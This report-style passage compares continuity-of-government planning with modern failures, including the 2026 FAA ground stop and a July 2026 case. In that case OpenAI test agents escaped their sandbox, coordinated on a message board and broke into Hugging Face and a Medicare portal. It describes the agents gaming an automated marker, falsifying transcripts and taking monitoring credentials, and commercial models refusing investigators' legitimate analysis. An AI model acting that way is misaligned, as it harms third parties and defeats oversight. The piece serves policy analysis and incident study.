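Some accounts list a second activation on 6 January 2021, when supporters of President Trump broke into the Capitol while Congress was counting the electoral votes. There is much less evidence for this activation than for the one on 11 September 2001.

The account of 6 January 2021 comes mainly from Mike Stiegler, the duty officer that day in the White House Situation Room, which has to stay in contact with the president and vice president at all times. When rioters entered the Capitol, his team had to work out where Vice President Mike Pence was, and then what would happen if they lost him. In a television interview with George Stephanopoulos, transcribed by Harvard Extension School, Stiegler agreed that the Situation Room had begun working through its continuity-of-government checklist, which he said covered the line of succession and moving to other locations.

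Stephanopoulos, the interviewer, supplied the word "checklist", and his phrasing may have made the event sound more formal than it was. But Stiegler used similar words himself in a passage from Stephanopoulos's book, reproduced by the political blog Crooks and Liars (2024): "We went into a continuity-of-government situation."

He was well placed to know, but he is a single witness speaking more than three years later, and no published official record appears to confirm an activation. He also does not describe anyone leaving for a relocation site. It seems safe to believe that staff prepared to use the plan, but whether that counts as activating it depends on how activation is defined.

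The case is interesting mainly because the president was safe and in the White House. The House committee that investigated the January 6 attack found that Trump knew by 1:21 p.m. that the Capitol was under attack but did not publicly tell the rioters to go home until 4:17 p.m. That interval was longer than the entire 2001 attack. The committee called his conduct a dereliction of duty.

Continuity planning is of little help here because its checklists, codes and bunkers are meant for finding a leader who is willing to act, and are based on the assumption that a president who is alive and informed will do so. Stiegler says his colleagues discussed the 25th Amendment, which allows the vice president and a majority of the Cabinet to declare a president unable to do the job. But that procedure requires the vice president, whom the rioters had put in danger. The next two people in line, the Speaker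 and the president pro tempore, had also been at the Capitol for the count.

A government could face a similar problem with AI if its leader was unharmed but did not believe a system was dangerous, or had a reason to keep it running.

### New directives and readiness levels

In May 2007 Bush replaced President Clinton's continuity directive with National Security Presidential Directive 51. It gave the White House, rather than the Department of Homeland Security, control of continuity planning. It also introduced four readiness levels, called continuity of government readiness conditions (COGCON).

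Level 4 applies on an ordinary working day. Level 3, which is usual during the president's annual speech to Congress, requires certain officials to tell a watch office where they are. At level 2, staff deploy to a relocation site with four hours' notice. At level 1, the government moves into fully staffed bunkers.

The levels let a president disperse part of the government on weak evidence, without the disruption of a full evacuation. They help much less if an attack begins while the government is at level 4, because four hours is more than twice as long as the hijackers needed in 2001.

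Congress had as much trouble learning about the new policy as it had with the old one. In July 2007 Representative Peter DeFazio asked to read the classified continuity plan. He sat on the House Homeland Security Committee, which was supposed to have access to secret information of this kind, but the White House refused his request.

Presidential Policy Directive 40 later replaced Bush's directive. It required every executive department and agency to build an overlapping capability, so that the country's eight essential functions would continue whatever happened to any one office. Separate directives contain the detailed instructions for agencies, the most recent being FEMA's *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024).

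The policy has since been revised several times. In December 2020, President Trump issued Executive Order 13961 on "federal mission resilience", with an executive committee to oversee it. President Biden revoked most of that order on 19 January 2025, his last full day in office. His *Executive Order on the Partial Revocation of Executive Order 13961* (2025) gave the committee's remaining role to a "Restricted Principals Committee", created by a new National Continuity Policy he signed the same day.

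Two months later, Trump's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) put that policy under review along with the rest. His national security adviser had 180 days, until mid-September 2025, to recommend what to revise, cancel or replace. The order lists Biden's policy, National Security Memorandum 32, but not Presidential Policy Directive 40. This suggests that Biden's memorandum had already replaced the older directive, although neither president's order states this.

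### Too many essential functions

A list of essential functions is useful only if it leaves some functions out, as the British planners at Corsham had learned. A hundred managers at a relocation site can keep only a small part of the federal government running.

The American system is meant to limit the list in stages. Each agency first identifies its "mission essential functions", the tasks it could not drop in an emergency. It then nominates the few that the eight national functions depend on, which become "primary mission essential functions". The Treasury, for example, might put dozens of tasks in the first group but only a handful, such as making federal payments, in the second.

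Trump's order names six official lists of functions and "lifelines", and calls the functions "overlapping and overbroad". This criticism has some merit, because an official in a crisis should not have to work out which of six lists applies. But the lists serve different purposes. The national and primary functions cover what the government itself must keep doing, whereas the emergency support functions organise federal help for places hit by a disaster. Merging them could bring back the competition for staff that Truman's 1952 order tried to prevent.

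The order gave the Secretary of Homeland Security a year to propose changes. It also told officials to move infrastructure and disaster policy away from an "all-hazards" approach, which prepares for the effects common to many emergencies, and towards plans based on particular risks. Its examples included cyber attacks, wildfires, hurricanes and space weather, but not AI. Planning for particular risks can save money, but it works badly for events nobody has listed, as the air-defence crews found in 2001.

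Both deadlines have passed, and the government appears not to have published a replacement for the continuity policy. One may exist in secret, as Reagan's 1982 directive once did.

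## When the networks fail: Estonia, Ukraine and the 2026 American flight stoppage

Software now does much of a government's work, so a government can fail in a way that Cold War planners hardly had to consider. Ministers can be safe in undamaged buildings while nobody in the country can look up who owns a house, pay a pension or see where an aircraft is. The Cold War precaution of keeping paper copies outside the capital doesn't help much if the pension office has no paper forms and no clerks who remember using them.

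A modern state has to protect its data, the programs that use the data, and the networks that connect them to staff and the public. Estonia and Ukraine have focused mostly on protecting data, by keeping copies abroad. The United States lost part of a network in November 2026, when a telecommunications fault stopped flights across the country for an evening.

### Estonia's data embassy

Estonia is small, borders Russia, and keeps some of its most important records only in digital form, including the official text of its laws. In 2007, during a dispute with Russia over a Soviet war memorial, attackers flooded the websites of Estonia's parliament, ministries and banks with traffic. An invasion could be worse, because an occupier could seize the records and rewrite them.

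In June 2017 Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg to create what it calls a data embassy, a set of Estonian government servers in a secure data centre owned by the Luxembourg state. The servers hold copies of about ten critical databases, including the registers of population, land, businesses and identity documents, and pension and treasury records. Estonia also wanted to be able to run some services from Luxembourg if its computers at home stopped working.

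The Vienna Convention of 1961 protects ordinary embassies but wasn't written with servers in mind, so Estonia and Luxembourg included similar protection in their own agreement. Luxembourg's officials can't enter the premises without Estonia's permission, and its courts can't have the servers searched or seized. Estonia therefore keeps legal control of the data stored in Luxembourg.

With these copies, a government in exile could still prove who its citizens were and what they had owned before an invasion. It would have much more trouble serving people at home, who would need electricity, an internet connection to Luxembourg and a way to prove their identity online. Copies that update automatically can pick up an attacker's changes, so a government also needs older versions that nobody can alter.

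### Ukraine's transfer of 2022

Ukraine did something similar in a hurry. Its rules had kept most state data on servers inside the country, where Russian missiles could reach them. On 17 February 2022, a week before Russia invaded, parliament passed a law allowing public bodies to use cloud services, meaning computers that a company runs elsewhere and rents out.

Amazon sent suitcase-sized storage devices into Ukraine through Poland. Officials copied government records onto them, and the company transferred the contents to its data centres abroad. By the end of the year it had reported moving more than 10 million gigabytes from ministries, universities and businesses. Microsoft also hosted government data and reported that an early Russian missile strike had targeted a government data centre.

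The transfer is a good example of relocation that worked with very little warning, partly because data is easier to move than a cabinet. But it depended on a law that parliament passed only just in time and on companies that were willing to help. Ukraine had no treaty like Estonia's to rely on if one of those companies withdrew.

A foreign copy can save records from destruction, but it doesn't protect the working systems, and the public still has to wait while somebody rebuilds them. In December 2024 a cyberattack took dozens of registers run by Ukraine's Justice Ministry offline, and people had trouble registering property sales and marriages until technicians restored the systems over the following weeks.

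### Dependence on AI suppliers

By March 2026 Ukraine was also planning for the loss of foreign AI models. In *Коли ШІ можуть вимкнути* ("When AI can be switched off"), the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал asked Danylo Tsvok, the digital ministry's chief AI officer, about this risk after a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had refused to loosen its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" and began phasing out its products, with possible exceptions for critical work, and Anthropic sued.

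The case showed that an office could lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to its performance. A ministry in another country would be in a weaker position than an American agency, because it might have no say in the dispute and no court to hear its complaint.

Tsvok described several precautions. Ukraine is building its own language model, and computing facilities called the AI Factory, so that critical systems, including military ones, can work without outside help. Meanwhile, it runs foreign models on servers under state control and designs its services so that one model can quickly replace another. Commercial models don't receive personal data. The government's assistant, Diia.AI, uses Google's Gemma, which receives only anonymised information.

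Running a model on the state's own servers is probably the most useful of these measures, because the supplier then can't switch it off from abroad. The supplier could still stop providing improvements and security fixes. A ministry that replaced one model with another would have to check the new one on its actual work before relying on it, because two models can answer the same request differently. Tsvok said the ministry stress-tests its products for vulnerabilities, but he didn't describe a drill in which staff replaced the model behind a live service.

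This plan is somewhat at odds with the 2022 transfer. Ukraine sent its data abroad to protect it from missiles, and it now wants its own AI infrastructure so that it depends less on foreign suppliers. Servers in Kyiv would be safe from a contract dispute with an American data-centre company but exposed to missiles. Ukraine could compromise by putting state-controlled servers in a friendly country under an agreement like Estonia's. That would cost more, and the government would still depend on the host country and the connection to it.

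### The flight stoppage of 13 November 2026

At 3:36 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November, American air traffic controllers began having trouble with their radar and radio. At 3:54 the FAA ordered a nationwide ground stop, which halted departures. According to WOKV's *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop*, the agency lifted it at 8:15 p.m.

The ground stop lasted four hours and 21 minutes. Many reports put it at "nearly five hours", which is closer to the length of the whole disruption, since the FAA dates the first technical problems to around 3:30. By either figure, it was the longest nationwide stop since September 2001.

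Counts of the cancelled flights also vary. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations that day, 9,082 of them by major airlines. The total later passed 18,000, and the disruption affected more than 1.5 million passengers, according to the Hindustan Times' *US could face more serious aviation outages without immediate action, official says* (2026). The FAA cautioned that the ground stop did not cause every cancellation on the 13th.

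The trouble came from a network that carries radar data and the radio signals between controllers and pilots. The contractor L3Harris runs it for the FAA. During work to replace old copper lines with optical fibre, a newly installed router (a device that directs traffic between parts of a network) began sending connection requests. Older equipment was soon receiving about 1,000 of them every four to five seconds and became unstable.

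Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy first said the fault affected all the regional centres that handle high-altitude flights, but the FAA later put the number at 17 of 22. These centres are as far apart as Anchorage, Houston and Indianapolis, so a single bomb could not have disabled them. The dispersal that Cold War planners wanted gave little protection here, because the centres shared a network and the fault could spread through it. The new router was at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas.

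Technicians stabilised the network by cutting off part of it. L3Harris blocked the El Dorado site and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where it had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. The FAA also disabled a broadcasting function on the routers responsible and, as a precaution, on about 60 similar ones. Isolation worked on this small scale, but the routers did not resist disconnection and the country could do without both sites for an evening. Engineers might not have those advantages in an AI emergency.

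Airlines took longer to recover than the network did. Aircraft were in the wrong cities, and pilots waiting on the ground could use up their legal working hours before takeoff. By Monday, however, only 73 of 25,586 flights were cancelled, according to data from the analytics firm Cirium reported in Boston 25 News' *FAA says new SMART system was not cause of nationwide ground stop*.

### Landing 3,500 aircraft

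Nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the FAA gave the order. Some turned back or diverted, and the rest continued. The FAA mainly stopped new departures, so that controllers had fewer aircraft to handle as the evening went on. In 2001, by contrast, it had told every aircraft to land at the nearest airport.

Controllers never lost radar and radio completely. *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that they used the remaining signals to land the aircraft safely. Critical military, police and emergency flights kept operating. In continuity terms, the FAA had cut its work to a short list of essential functions within 18 minutes.

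Duffy credited "well-known procedures" in a briefing covered by Boston 25 News' *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights*. A regional controller normally watches one block of airspace on a screen. As an aircraft leaves the block, the controller checks that it has appeared on the next controller's screen, then tells the pilot to change radio frequency. If the screens become unreliable, controllers can hand over aircraft by talking to each other. Pilots also have a planned route and assigned altitude to follow until they hear otherwise.

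On 28 April 2025, controllers in Philadelphia were guiding aircraft to Newark airport, in New Jersey, when they lost both radar and radio. AccuWeather's *Inside the multi-day meltdown at Newark airport*, a CNN report, quotes a recording of one controller telling a United Airlines pilot, "We lost our radar so just stay on the arrival and maintain 6000". The "arrival" is a published route into the airport. If a pilot stays on it at a fixed height, controllers can keep other aircraft away from the plane without seeing it. Another controller refused a small aircraft permission to enter the busy airspace and told its pilot to call the tower when he got closer.

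No aircraft crashed, but at least five FAA employees took 45 days of trauma leave. The Newark controllers were guiding only about 15 to 20 aircraft when the equipment failed. The manual procedures are sound, but they put heavy strain on a few skilled people, and the United States is already short of several thousand controllers.

Manual fallbacks are also slow. In September 2025 a fault in Denver forced controllers to hand over flights manually, and delays averaged 30 to 45 minutes, according to the Hindustan Times' *Over 1,800 flights disrupted at Dallas airports due to telecom outage*. A manual fallback can finish work already in progress and keep a few urgent flights going, but it can't support a normal day's traffic of about 45,000 flights. A government that relies on one has to decide beforehand what it will stop doing.

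### Three explanations of the fault

Officials blamed old equipment from the start. President Trump called the air traffic control system "ancient", and Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin cited 50-year-old equipment and copper wire. Duffy used the failure to ask Congress for $50 billion, up from about $30 billion that morning.

L3Harris gave a different explanation on 30 November. Its investigation had found that two types of router were incompatible, and that a recent change from copper to fibre had made the problem worse. The company asked the router's manufacturer to modify the software.

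The next day Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told a House committee that the probable cause was a bad installation. According to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, he said an L3Harris technician had tried to install the router on 21 October and given up. The technician came back on 13 November and had trouble again, unaware that a fault in the main fibre line was keeping the router from configuring itself. Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it through", and the flood of messages began on a backup copper line.

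All three accounts could be true. A faulty line may have led to a bad installation, which exposed the incompatibility and sent more traffic than old equipment could handle. But each account suits the party giving it. The contractor puts much of the responsibility on the manufacturer, the FAA puts it on the contractor, and the administration's account supports spending more money. Sheldon Jacobson, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suggested in Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* that both sides might be trying to avoid liability.

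The Amarillo router also malfunctioned, and L3Harris had installed it weeks before, so one technician forcing one installation was probably not the only problem. Bedford himself said the incident had revealed "a dormant vulnerability" in the network's design. His findings were preliminary, and the FAA has stopped installing the new routers while it investigates.

The FAA had also had a warning in November 2009, when a router problem disrupted air traffic without grounding the whole country. The agency responded with procedures to make changes to the system safer, but Bedford told the committee, "I don't think those have been effective", according to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*. One fairly easy change would be to do such work at night. The FAA already does this at its major facilities, but it has usually worked on remote sites during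 the day because it assumed a fault there would have little effect elsewhere.

### Suspicions of an attack or an AI fault

For several hours nobody could say whether the failure was deliberate. Mullin said there was "zero evidence" of a cyberattack or a rogue AI system, but investigators had not yet ruled out either, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Thousands of US flights canceled, delayed as air travel system recovers* (2026). It was reasonable to ask about AI, because OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face four months earlier. By 15 November Duffy was saying there was no indication of a cyberattack.

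Suspicion also fell on SMART, an $875 million AI tool that the FAA had begun using at all 22 regional centres three days before the stoppage. When reporters asked about it that evening, Mullin said officials were looking into a possible connection, as Carr writes in *Could the FAA's AI Rollout be Connected to the National Ground Stop?*. The FAA and the tool's developer, Air Space Intelligence, denied that it had played any part.

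Both have an interest in saying so, but the denial is believable. SMART combines about 200 streams of data, such as weather and staffing, to predict congestion and suggest other routes. Specialists near Washington review its suggestions and pass recommendations to the FAA's command centre, and controllers make the decisions. iAfrica's *FAA's New AI Air Traffic Tool Faces Scrutiny After US Ground Stop* quotes the developer's chief executive as saying of the human operators, "They are the decider, they are the judge." Investigators traced the flood of messages to routers at two sites, so the stoppage was an ordinary telecommunications failure.

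House Democrats had already asked for an audit of SMART in October. They complained that frontline staff had little say in its design and received limited training, and they worried that it might invent safety-critical information. These concerns are separate from the stoppage, but they affect the manual fallback. If controllers come to rely on a tool to plan around congestion, they will need regular practice planning without it.

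### Backups that fail together

The Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026) reports that the November failure at times affected both primary and backup lines. Similar failures happened in 2025. At Newark, the backup line did not take over at once. In September, Dallas's two main airports stopped departures for about five hours after somebody cut two fibre-optic cables, one on the primary path for radar, radio and computer data and one on the secondary. The FAA said L3Harris had failed to make sure the backups worked, according to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*. Staff found another way to release flights from their gates, but an American Airlines executive called it extremely slow.

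On 21 September 2026, less than two months before the nationwide stop, one severed cable in New Jersey knocked out both the primary and backup circuits at a regional radar facility. FOX 5 Atlanta's *What happened the last time the FAA grounded all departing flights* (2026) lists it among a long series of such faults.

As with the two conditions for nuclear retaliation, a second line adds little if it runs through the same cable as the first, uses the same software or depends on a contractor who hasn't tested it. Similarly, a copy of Estonia's data in Luxembourg is safe from a fire in Tallinn, but an attacker who steals an administrator's password can delete both copies if that password opens both systems.

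### Plans for a "black" cyberattack

The United States has a national plan for failures that somebody causes on purpose. The *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* sets out how federal agencies, states, companies and foreign partners would work together. The government first published it in 2016, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released a draft update in December 2024. Public consultation on the draft ended in February 2025.

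The plan rates incidents on six levels. The Greek financial newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, in *ΗΠΑ* (2026), lists them in a summary of a *Newsweek* article published after the flight stoppage.

| Level | Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Unconfirmed or insignificant |
| 1 | Green | Unlikely to have wider effects |
| 2 | Yellow | May have wider effects |
| 3 | Orange | Likely to have a measurable effect on national security, public safety or the economy |
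| 4 | Red | Likely to have serious consequences |
| 5 | Black | An imminent threat to critical infrastructure, the stability of the government or lives |

A high-level federal response begins at level 3, which may be too late or too rarely reached. *Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland*, an article published by the US Army War College, examined three cases and found that two never reached that level, although their effects were nationwide. The government therefore did not have to form the group that coordinates its agencies, and coordination suffered.

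The scale also requires officials to judge an incident while they still know little about it. CISA warned in 2022 that the first two days after a cyberattack could be confused, with poor communications and lost digital evidence. But the FAA could order its ground stop within 18 minutes because it only needed to know that radar and radio were unreliable, not why. This is an argument for keeping some of the "all-hazards" planning that President Trump's 2025 order told officials to move away from.

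A black-level attack would probably damage several services at once. A federal advisory council warned in 2018 that a large collapse of the power grid could spread to water, telecommunications, transport, banking, fuel and health care. Officials would then have to coordinate repairs over networks that weren't working properly. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a gap in federal command during such an attack and proposes an operations centre where representatives of CISA, the FBI, the Energy Department, the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and local governments could talk in person. Like Raven Rock, it would work best if some of the staff were already there, since officials might not be able to reach them by telephone.

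Officials do rehearse parts of the response. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024) describes a national exercise in April 2024 with more than 2,200 participants. In the scenario, attackers exploited badly configured cloud services, and participants practised responding, sharing information and coordinating, skills that were missing from the conference calls of 2001.

Restoring a system needs a different kind of practice. An agency could take a test version of its pension register offline and time how long it takes to rebuild from the separate copy, while clerks make the most urgent payments by hand. The agency would learn whether the copy is complete, and whether the staff who know how to restore the register can log in when the system that checks their passwords is also down.

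## The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into another company's computers. OpenAI took nine days to realise it. Another of its agents had got into an Australian government website in June, and the government did not find out until September. By contrast, air traffic controllers knew within minutes that something was wrong on 13 November 2026, because their radar and radios stopped working properly.

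Cold War continuity planners assumed they would know when a catastrophe had begun. They worried that a missile might arrive without warning, but even then they would know about the attack once the first bomb exploded. Neither of the AI incidents was a catastrophe, but they give some idea of how quickly people would notice one that began the same way.

### From the break-in to the last shutdown

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and the other was a research model it never meant to release. The tests ran in a sealed-off environment, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents reached the public internet from that environment on 8 July. On Saturday 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share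 AI models and datasets. Within 13 hours they had gone from controlling one machine to having administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's network.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and locked the agents out on 13 July. Three days later it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described an attack by an autonomous AI system. The company could not identify the model or its owner. It also reported the attack to law enforcement. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data.

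On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its own network. Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and said so publicly on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* points out.

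OpenAI detected a later intrusion into its own systems, not the attack on Hugging Face itself, and connected the two by comparing evidence with Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, or if Hugging Face had missed them, the discovery might have taken much longer.

Shutting everything down was also slow. OpenAI needed nine days to find the last model, even though it was searching its own computers for its own models. By 23 July, staff reported they had stopped all work using that family of research models. On 25 July, OpenAI halted training and use of the model mainly responsible, along with the models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down another version it had overlooked.

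### The warnings since May

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs before the July attack.

Around 26 May an internal team saw unauthorised internet access and an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that were supposed to work alone left notes for each other. On 27 June responders traced an alarm from a monitoring tool to a cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded an internal software service, which failed. The next day responders found that agents had taken control of the service, so they took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had found another way out.

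Staff dealt with the immediate technical fault but missed the larger pattern. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at the time, or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. Information failed to get from staff to leaders in much the same way on 11 September 2001.

OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The FAA's ground stop in November followed similar logic. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. This would be a circuit breaker, a shutdown prepared in advance that triggers at a set threshold.

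OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company expanded the monitoring after learning exactly what it had missed, so the claim is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch something unfamiliar.

### What the agents were doing

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

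An outsider would have found the reason for the attack very hard to guess. The cybersecurity test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of these were probably impossible. Agents given the unsolved tasks looked for ways to cheat, and these tasks made up 93 per cent of those discussed on the board. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they expected an automated marker to check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the marker, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers they already had.

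Cold War planners hoped that a political crisis would give them days or weeks of strategic warning. This attack grew out of a routine test and a mistake about how the test was marked. It involved no hostile government and no demands. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the events, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

The agents also developed some of the arrangements that continuity planners value. A few coordinated the rest and gave out assignments, and one passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger computing budget. At about 1:30 a.m. UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the attack's leading coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect an outside process ended the runs.

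In continuity-of-government terms, this was an accidental decapitation. Activity fell considerably, but the remaining agents carried on, and 23 hours later they were downloading Hugging Face's private source code. This is only one case, but it suggests that responders should not count on stopping the agents in charge to end such an attack.

The investigation had serious limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had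 falsified, apparently in small experiments aimed at the automated marker. A government investigating a worse incident could have the same trouble with its evidence and less time to resolve it.

### Twelve weeks to tell Australia

On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicine failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents the government released in November to reconstruct what followed.

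The agent accessed some non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles as calling the impact "relatively minor".

OpenAI discovered the intrusion while reviewing old test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had recorded the case by 12 August, but the company did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. It did so through a publicly available email address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

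The message then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw it about 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily check of the inbox. After a weekend, staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The minister's advisers received a briefing on 17 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the case on 19 September. One of the minister's staff had suggested notifying the institute the following Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

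Services Australia had rated the incident "low" in impact, which was reasonable if impact means damage. But the rating did not reflect that an AI system had broken into a government website without anyone telling it to, which had not happened in Australia before. The American scale for cyber incidents could have the same weakness, because it also ranks events mainly by their likely consequences.

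Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the intrusion without the email. When a committee member asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, he said staff had seen it as a technical matter for their technical counterparts, KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports. OpenAI reported a later case, in New South Wales, within 48 hours.

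### Minutes before and weeks after

The table sets the delays beside the radar warning that American planners expected to have by 1963.

| Interval | Length | Before or after the event |
|---|---|---|
| Radar warning of a land-based missile | About 15 minutes | Before |
| First sighting of the agents' message board (26 May) to the Hugging Face break-in (11 July) | 46 days | Before |
| Hugging Face break-in to the victim's public notice (16 July) | 5 days | After |
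| Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI's finding about its own agents (20 July) | 9 days | After |
| Medicare break-in (18 June) to OpenAI's internal record (12 August) | 55 days | After |
| Medicare break-in to the email to Australia (10 September) | 84 days | After |

Nine days is more than 800 times as long as the radar warning, and 84 days is about 8,000 times as long. More importantly, OpenAI and the Australian government found out after the break-ins, so officials waiting for an alert before moving to a shelter or handing over their duties would have done neither beforehand.

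The 46 days before the Hugging Face attack were far more time than a nuclear planner could have hoped for. But warning time begins only when somebody recognises the attack, and nobody at OpenAI understood what the message board could lead to. Recognising the danger better would have helped much more than evacuating faster.

The incidents are fairly good evidence that preparations for a catastrophe could go unnoticed, but only weak evidence that the catastrophe itself could. A failing power grid is obvious to everyone, the Medicare intrusion went unnoticed partly because it did so little harm, and Hugging Face caught its attackers within about two days. Containment is easiest during the preparations, when there is the least to notice. Agents had administrator-level access at Hugging Face for about a day before the company locked them out, and agents with a different aim could have used that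 day to destroy things.

### Essential people and compromised networks

No leader was in danger in either case, so none needed to be moved to a bunker. The response depended on the engineers on call at OpenAI and Hugging Face, and a few security staff at Services Australia. Weekends slowed some of them down, or at least gave the agents more time. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

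The responders could not fully depend on their networks and tools either. On 19 July, in the hours between the first alert and the order to stop, agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An AI system trying to avoid shutdown could have used such access to hide alarms or interfere with the response.

Hugging Face first tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran an openly available model on their own machines and finished the analysis in hours. They advise other organisations to test such a model and have it ready before they need it. Ukraine runs models on state-controlled servers for a similar reason.

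Both incidents left society intact. Medicare kept running, and Australia lost the use of only one old statistics portal. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content the agents reached at Hugging Face was five datasets, though they also took some of the company's code and credentials.

Neither event threatened a government's survival, and neither meets the strict definition of loss of control, because OpenAI could stop the agents without great difficulty. The agents at Hugging Face did not resist much when they lost access. Some waited for the connection to come back, and one noted on the message board that its credentials no longer worked.

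OpenAI also argues that its products are much safer than the test setup. In its preliminary experiments, models' tendency to break into outside systems fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and controls used in those products. OpenAI produced this result itself, and it offers limited reassurance about testing, where companies deliberately remove safeguards from their most capable models.

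### A company with the evidence and the off switch

In a nuclear crisis, the state has the radar, the codes and the authority to act, but in this attack a private company, OpenAI, had nearly all of their equivalents. Hugging Face could lock the agents out of its own systems, and Australia could take a website offline, but only OpenAI could stop the agents themselves, which it did on its own authority. A government that wanted to order a shutdown before 20 July would not have known which company to contact.

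For several days, neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew whose agents were responsible. A government under pressure to respond during that time might have blamed a rival state for an American laboratory accident. Schneier asks readers to imagine that a Chinese company's model had attacked Hugging Face, and says this "would be an international crisis".

OpenAI also had the records that investigators needed. Information Age reports that the company was using about 7,000 specialised chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, to search roughly 50 million gigabytes of data for similar incidents. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations. An outside body would need the company's data to run such a search, and few could afford it.

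The public therefore depends heavily on the company's willingness to report. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that a group of OpenAI's agents had earlier taken over a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The company said its disclosure practices needed to expand and that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

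According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log all such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious, or at least review the company's investigation. The Australian government is considering compulsory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome. In the Medicare case, a strict reporting law could have eliminated most of the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, but not the 55 days before that, when OpenAI itself did not know about the incident.

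## Emergency plans for AI systems that escape control

OpenAI was able to stop its agents in July 2026 because they were running on its own computers. If they had copied themselves into other companies' data centres, someone would have needed the authority to close those too, and to know which to close first. Few people have written plans for this. The most complete is Gruetzemacher's framework of May 2026, which begins after an AI system has escaped and does not cover how to detect or confirm the escape. The American and Chinese governments have also begun to organise since September, but so far they have mostly held meetings and set deadlines.

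### Accidents and adversaries

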